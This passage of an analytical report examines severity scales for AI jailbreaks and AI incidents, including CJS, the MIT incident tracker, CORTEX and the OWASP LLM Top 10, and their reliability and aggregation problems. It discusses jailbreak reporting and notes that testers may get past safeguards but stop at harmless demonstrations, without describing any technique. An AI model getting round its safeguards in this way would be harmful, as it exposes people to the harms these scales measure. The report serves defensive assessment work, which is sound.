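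Grading also helps researchers little if nobody reads their reports. Google helped draft the scale, yet Barton-Cooper and Gleave list Google DeepMind among the companies that exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programmes. When Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI in October 2025, the only reply was automated. Anthropic has an open channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Researchers can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement and may report the same technique to other developers, but Anthropic doesn't pay them.

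CNAS wants the US government to collect reports centrally, assess their severity and respond accordingly. That would remove the developer's incentive to understate severity, but a government may have reasons to overstate it. In June, officials restricted two models over a technique that, on Anthropic's evidence, gave attackers nothing new. Under CJS, the same evidence would probably make the technique CJS-0. The scale therefore makes Anthropic's argument a rule, which is a good reason for someone else to check the evidence. This doesn't justify rejecting the rule, because a jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers can do is unlikely to cause much harm.

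Scoring a jailbreak by capability gain can understate its severity when the tester holds back. A researcher who gets past a safeguard may deliberately stop at a harmless demonstration, which by itself shows no capability gain, even though the same technique might enable something much more harmful. The assessor should find out what else the technique can do before finishing the assessment.

### Whether assessors would agree

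No published study has tested whether two assessors would give the same jailbreak the same CJS level. CJS has four axes, half as many as the questions in CVSS version 3.1, so assessors have fewer chances to disagree. If they agreed on each axis 77 per cent of the time, the rate that would account for the Commerce Department's CVSS result, they would agree on all four 35 per cent of the time. In some of the other cases, they would still reach the same level.

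But the CJS questions may be harder to answer. To score capability gain, an assessor has to know what current scanners, attack tools and other AI models can do, which changes from month to month. To score discoverability, the assessor has to guess how long a stranger would take to find a technique the assessor already knows, and knowing it tends to make finding it look easier than it was. And since the levels are meant to be exponential, assessors who differ by one level disagree about whether a jailbreak is several times as serious.

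Even a yes-or-no judgment about a model's output can be unreliable. For version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, used an AI model to judge whether each response broke the rules. The judge had a false-safe rate (harmful responses it passed) of 17.1 per cent and a false-unsafe rate (harmless responses it flagged) of 29.7 per cent. Newer judges may do better, and a human assessor with time to investigate certainly could, but scoring a jailbreak with CJS requires much more than a yes-or-no judgment.

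A consistency test would take little work. Several companies could separately score the same 30 jailbreaks, with the company names removed, and publish how often they agreed on each axis. The results would also show whether developers gave lower scores to jailbreaks of their own models than outsiders did.

### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as similar to CVSS and names three criteria: capability gain, scope, and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy. These closely match three of the four CJS axes. A scale with only those three would not change when a secret technique became public, so its levels would be more stable than CJS levels but less useful for measuring urgency.

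Resilient Cyber had warned in its article on CJS that the worst outcome would be a separate scale for every developer and regulator. The Forum can reduce that danger because its members include several of the leading developers. The newsletter was also concerned that the companies whose models are rated would own the scale, and the Forum can't settle that. Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent body and sees OWASP as the most natural home, though its author discloses being a founding member of AIVSS. FIRST is a partial precedent, since software makers help maintain CVSS but share the work with NIST and CERT/CC.

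## Scoring AI incidents after the harm

CJS and the other AI scores described so far rate what an attacker could do, but an incident score has to rate harm that has already happened. The exploitability half of the CVSS formula is therefore of no use for scoring incidents. If an analyst kept the version 3.1 formula and chose the most exploitable value for all four exploitability metrics, every harmful incident would score at least 5.3.

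The CVSS impact metrics also fit AI incidents badly. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites a Dutch system that wrongly identified thousands of families as childcare benefit fraudsters. The families lost money and suffered unequal treatment. If no data leaked and the system ran as its makers intended, the event would score 0 under CVSS.

So an incident score has to measure realised harm directly. It would be most useful if people could add up the scores to tell whether AI did more harm this year than last. For that, assessors would have to be able to rate each kind of harm and combine the ratings into one number. A given score would also have to represent the same amount of harm for an injury as for a data leak, and adding the scores of separate incidents would have to give a meaningful total.

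### Harm that is unknown, late or disputed

The two best-known lists of AI incidents define an incident differently, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). The AI Incident Database (AIID), which relies on submitted reports, includes alleged harm and near misses. The monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, counts an event as an incident only if it involves harm. It separately lists events that could plausibly lead to an incident as hazards.

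Near misses are useful for learning lessons, but a severity scale that includes them can fail to distinguish them from actual harm. An older scale on the AI Incident Database rates an event Severe if a small number of people "were or were almost gravely injured or killed", so a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian can get the same rating as one that stops just short of hitting one. The harm taxonomy described in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) avoids this problem by separating harm that has occurred from harm that may occur.

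Often nobody knows how bad the harm was. On the older scale, 19 incidents are rated Minor, 12 Moderate and 6 Severe, while the severity of another 16 is unclear or unknown. Harm can also emerge late, as when a hospital learns after two years that its software missed tumours, so a rating needs a date and someone to revise it. In other cases the harm is certain but its cause is disputed, and one number can't record both the size of the harm and the doubt about its cause. For example, if a man dies after months of conversation with a chatbot, his family and the company may agree on the severity but disagree about whether the chatbot contributed.

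When information is missing, CVSS assumes the worst case. An incident scale that did the same would rate every thinly reported event as a disaster, while one that assumed no harm would hide any harm from events that nobody had investigated.

### The MIT tracker's ratings

The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds severity ratings to the AIID's reports. Its developer, Mylius (2025), explains in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that the tool prompted the language model Claude Sonnet twice for each incident. In response to the first prompt, the model summarised the reports, listed the harms and classified the risk. In response to the second, it rated the severity of each kind of harm from the structured list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to mistakes. The tool also stores a short justification for every decision and a confidence rating based on how much information the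 reports contain.

The scale started with ten kinds of harm, such as physical harm, financial loss and privacy infringement. It now has 13, each rated on five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*. An incident with no reported harm of a given kind is rated Negligible, the lowest level, for that kind. The scale has no formula for combining the ratings.

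Mylius's spot checks suggested that about 20 per cent of severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points on a five-level scale, where two points separate the middle from the top. A few differed by much more.

A more formal check followed in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately read the reports on ten incidents and rated each incident for ten kinds of harm. The study measured their agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.31 for severity, which the study describes as only "Fair", and 0.56 for which risk tier of the EU's AI Act applied.

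Eight models then rated the same incidents, and several matched or beat the human figure of 0.31 on severity. They had an easier test than the reviewers, because the researchers compared them with labels that the two reviewers had agreed on after discussion, which should contain fewer errors than one person's first attempt. Haiku 4.5 was among the models that most clearly beat the human figure, although it was the least self-consistent of the eight, averaging 69 per cent when it classified the same incident repeatedly. The result therefore reflects the difficulty of the task more than the ability of the models. The MIT team calls the study a pilot and plans a larger one.

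People can probably rate some harms well, such as the number of deaths. Mylius found that ratings varied more in the qualitative categories, where they depend on how a report describes the event. A scale could reduce that variation by defining its levels with counts, but this wouldn't work for harms that can't be counted, such as damage to democratic norms.

### Averages in another form

Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) propose the newest formula in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*. They accept that severity ratings are ordinal and look for a way to rank kinds of harm without assuming equal distances between levels. They use the tracker's ratings of 1,498 incidents, exported on 10 June 2026. The export gives each of ten kinds of harm three ratings from 0 to 5, for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the report.

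They start with a measure called AIH, which comes from *AI Harmonics*. For one kind of harm, they plot the share of incidents at or below each level against the level's rank, and take the area under the curve. With six evenly spaced ranks, that area works out as

AIH = (average rating + 0.5) ÷ 6

The measure therefore averages the ratings with equal steps between levels, which the method was meant to avoid. An AIH of 0.2499 for direct environmental harm corresponds to an average rating of 1.00, and an AIH of 0.3588 for malicious content corresponds to 1.65.

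Giudici and colleagues then use a version of the Gini index to combine the three ratings. Economists use the index to measure how unequally people share income. Here it measures how unequally incidents are distributed across the five severity levels. The index is high when most incidents fall at one level and low when they spread out.

| Kind of harm | Average direct rating | Combined index (volume-Gini) |
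|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 1.00 | 0.658 |
| Infrastructure | 1.01 | 0.656 |
| Property | 1.06 | 0.643 |
| Physical | 1.14 | 0.626 |
| Democracy | 1.14 | 0.600 |
| Differential treatment | 1.33 | 0.554 |
| Financial | 1.34 | 0.542 |
| Privacy | 1.37 | 0.537 |
| Civil rights | 1.40 | 0.525 |
| Malicious content | 1.65 | 0.499 |

The order by index is the reverse of the order by direct AIH. Environmental harm comes first by index because almost no incident involved any, so nearly all incidents have the same low rating. The paper's second index, the relative distance-Gini, is 0.461 for environmental harm. It would be 0.462 if every incident had the same rating, whether that rating was 1 or 5.

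Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value does not by itself mean greater severity, but they suggest that the categories at the top of this table may deserve closer examination when people set priorities. On these data, an organisation that followed the suggestion would start with the harms the tracker recorded least often.

In the earlier paper, Vei and colleagues applied AIH to a different incident list, the AIAAIC Repository, and found that political and physical harms were the most concentrated. In the MIT data, physical harm ranks seventh out of ten for direct AIH. The results don't strictly conflict, because the two lists use different categories and annotators, but priorities that depend on the choice of database are a weak basis for policy.

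Vei and colleagues also compared AIH with the Criticality Index, an older cyber-risk measure that averages ranks, and took a strong correlation as support. But they state that each measure is a linear transformation of the other when both use the same rankings, so the correlation was guaranteed. The paper's other tests changed the annotations and the order of the levels, and the ranking of harms stayed stable. This shows that the measure is robust to noise, but gives no evidence that the top-ranked harms are the worst.

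### CORTEX

Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, use incident records to score types of failure. They sorted AIID incidents into 29 groups, such as prompt injection and discriminatory outcomes, and gave each group a likelihood (L) and an impact (I) from 0 to 5. Likelihood depends on how often the group appears in the database compared with the others. Impact depends on the kind of harm, the people exposed and the laws that might apply. With the default settings,

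U = 1 − e^(−3 × L × I ÷ 25)

CORTEX score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R

The other inputs describe the system and run from 0 to 1. For a public chatbot, Muhammad and colleagues set the sensitivity of the setting (C) at 0.70, the level of regulation and oversight (G) at 0.75, technical exposure (T) at 0.60, public reach (E) at 0.70 and the risk left after safeguards (R) at 0.60. These inputs add 0.4375 to every score for the chatbot. Prompt injection has a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 4, so U is 0.909 and adds 0.318. The score is 0.318 + 0.4375 = 0.756, which is High.

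The fixed contribution limits how much the failure itself can change the score. Every chatbot score falls between 0.438 and 0.770, so none can be Critical (0.85 or more) or Minimal (below 0.30). The 29 groups share only 12 different scores, and 12 of the groups are tied at either 0.705 or 0.756. CVSS scores cluster in the same way, for a similar reason. Muhammad and colleagues' curve also flattens towards the top, although they say it makes scores rise disproportionately for the worst combinations. Raising L × I from 0 to 5 adds 0.158 to the score, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds 0.014.

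The paper gives a likelihood of 0 to two groups, overtrust caused by a system's interface and abuse of feedback loops, although its table lists two incidents for one and three for the other. Both groups still score 0.438. The incident counts for the 29 groups add up to 624, but the text describes sorting more than 1,200 incidents. Oddly, better oversight raises an organisation's risk score, because an organisation gets a higher G if outside auditors can check its AI management than if it only documents its processes.

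Muhammad and colleagues set the weights by assumption, and users may change them. To demonstrate the method, they made small random changes to the inputs and recalculated the scores 1,000 times for each of ten groups. For discriminatory outcomes, the median was 0.769, against an original score of 0.770. A simulation centred on the assumed inputs will nearly always return a score close to the original. It measures how much small input errors affect the score, but not whether the inputs or weights were right.

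CORTEX also can't rate an incident. A fatal misdiagnosis and a wrong restaurant address could both fall under false outputs, and each would add one to that group's count. The count also doesn't show how likely the failure is, because the database lists only failures.

### Agreement with CVSS and with costs

Scores for AI harm are rarely checked against outside evidence. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) attempted two such checks in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*. They trained a neural network to predict the severity of threats to machine-learning systems. The network used a graph that links CVEs to the software they affect, to discussions of them on GitHub and to known attack techniques. They compared its predictions with CVSS base scores and with the recorded costs of incidents in the AIID.

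| Compared with | Cases | Rank correlation (Spearman) | Rank correlation (Kendall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS base scores | 651 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Incident costs | 87 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

A rank correlation is 1 if two lists have the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. Leaving ties aside, Kendall's version can be converted into the share of pairs that both lists put in the same order, which would be 50 per cent by chance. A correlation of 0.47 means that the network and CVSS put about 74 per cent of pairs in the same order, and 0.42 means about 71 per cent for costs.

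The comparison with CVSS is largely circular. The network's inputs include each flaw's CVSS vector string, and its training target was a blend of the CVSS base score (50%), exploitability score (30%) and impact score (20%). A correlation with CVSS therefore shows mainly that the network learned some of the CVSS data it was given. FIRST's formula calculates base scores exactly from the same strings.

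Even without the circularity, agreement with CVSS could show only that a new score can substitute for CVSS. A model that read only a flaw's description and closely matched trained analysts' scores could be used when nobody had time to score the flaw, but it would share any faults in the judgments behind CVSS. A score meant to improve on CVSS should disagree with it where CVSS is wrong, and those disagreements would lower the correlation. The test also can't validate scores for harms such as the Dutch benefit accusations, which CVSS would score at 0.

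Costs are a much better check on the scores because they come from outside the scoring system. The correlation of 0.58 is encouraging, but with 87 cases the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.7. Where they report the comparison, Foundjem and colleagues do not explain who estimated the costs or how the 87 cases differ from the rest. Incidents with a known cost are probably those in which a company lost money, whereas the harm to someone wrongly rejected by a hiring program seldom has a recorded cost. The paper also gives the overlap between the ten most severe predictions and the ten costliest incidents as 0.78. A share of ten has to be a multiple of 0.1, so this figure isn't possible unless it averages several runs.

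They also tried the scores in a security operations centre, where 16 analysts handled 412 incidents over two weeks. Software sorted the alerts into three queues by predicted severity, and the average time before an analyst took action fell from 37 minutes to 28. This is a practical benefit, but it is weak evidence that the scores measure severity, because any sensible division into queues might have helped.

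### Votes and incident records

Earlier editions of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranking of security risks in software built on language models, relied on practitioners' judgment. For the latest edition, OWASP (2026) gave practitioners' votes 75 per cent of the weight and incident data the other 25 per cent.

Steve Wilson, the project's co-chair, told ReversingLabs that the team had gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harm. Its classifiers found that 6,639 had enough detail to sort. He said this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to influence the ranking.

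Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection kept first place despite relatively few recorded incidents, so the votes and the data differed on the top risk. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes the project's own comment that the two "parted ways in specific, useful places".

When votes and incident data conflict, the weights can determine the ranking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that prompt injection scores 10 out of 10 in the votes and 2 in the incident data, while another risk scores 7 and 10. If votes count for 75 percent and data for 25, prompt injection ranks higher, 8.0 to 7.75. If the split is 70 to 30, it ranks lower, 7.6 to 7.9. OWASP would have to show that 75 percent is a better weight than 70 before anyone could treat such a small lead as a finding.

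The voters may still be right. A low count can mean that a risk is rare, that defences are working, or that victims record the result, such as a data leak, but never learn the cause. Many of the records also come from vulnerability databases, so the 25 per cent is partly a count of flaws. It measures how often each type appears rather than how much damage it did. Publishing the two rankings side by side would let readers see where they differ and look into why.

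### Comparing one kind of harm with another

Mylius explicitly does not claim that a given level means the same for different kinds of harm. The tracker's scale is meant only to rank harms of the same kind, such as one privacy infringement against another. Yet the search page, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident view*, lets users sort incidents by their highest severity score in any category. A level-4 privacy infringement then appears next to a level-4 physical injury, and above every level-3 injury, as if the levels were equivalent.

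The older AIID scale equates different kinds of harm in its definitions. An event is Severe if it gravely injures or kills a small number of people, or if it significantly disrupts financial or political interests across a region. Readers can at least see this equivalence and object to it. A similar equivalence is harder to see in a survey described in MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*. Experts spread 100 points over five severity levels for each AI risk, using a table that defines the levels for ten kinds of harm. An expert who put 20 points on the top level might have been thinking of deaths or of financial losses, and the average doesn't distinguish them.

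People could agree on how to weigh leaked medical files against broken legs, as courts do when they award damages, but the weighting would be a policy choice that data alone can't settle, like the CVSS weights.

Adding up the ratings within an incident has the same problem, and it can also give several minor harms a higher total than one catastrophic harm. With 13 kinds of harm coded from 1 (Negligible) to 5 (Catastrophic), an incident that harmed nobody would total 13, one that caused a catastrophe of a single kind would total 17, and one with minor harm of five kinds would total 18.

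### Adding up a year

Even if assessors agreed on every rating and all the incidents involved the same kind of harm, a yearly total would still depend on which numbers stand for the levels. For example, if year A has four incidents at level 2, and year B has one at level 4 and one at level 1, either year could have the higher total, depending on the numbers chosen.

| Numbers for levels 1 to 4 | Total for year A | Total for year B | Worse year |
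|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 8 | 5 | A |
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 8 | 9 | B |
| 1, 10, 100, 1,000 | 40 | 1,001 | B |

All three sets of numbers keep the levels in order, so an ordinal scale gives no reason to prefer one. Year A looks 60 per cent worse with the first set, and year B looks 25 times worse with the last. Assuming that each level is twice as harmful as the one below is enough to make year B look worse.

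In real data, equal steps between ratings let trivial events dominate the total. In the June export, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents are rated 1 for direct financial harm, and ten are rated 5. Judging from the AIH value, the ratings add up to about 2,000. The incidents rated 1 contribute 1,166 of those points, and the ten rated 5 contribute 50. If each level counted ten times as much as the one below, those ten would contribute 100,000.

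If one year has at least as many incidents as another at or above every severity level, and more at or above at least one, its total will be higher whatever numbers are assigned to the levels, as long as they are positive and rise with severity. Years A and B don't meet this condition, because A has more incidents overall and B has more at the top of the scale. Publishing the count at each level, not just a single total, would let readers see this.

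Incident counts are also limited because they depend on who reports. When *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* appeared, the AIID listed 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor listed 9,218. According to the paper, AI harm is so underreported that even a database that counts some incidents twice probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* puts the tracker's current total at 1,600 and warns that the sample is biased because reporting to the AIID is voluntary.

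The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* reports that incidents with moderate or high severity in several categories almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. The increase could come from more harm or from more journalists covering AI. Telling these apart would require a consistent measure of reporting effort, or data on a kind of harm that people must report by law. Even with a complete list of incidents, the tracker would miss harm that builds up across many events, such as job losses, because it rates incidents one at a time.

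When the MIT team adopts a new model and new instructions, it plans to reclassify every report in the database. This should prevent a change of method from looking like a change in harm, as can happen when a chart mixes versions of CVSS.
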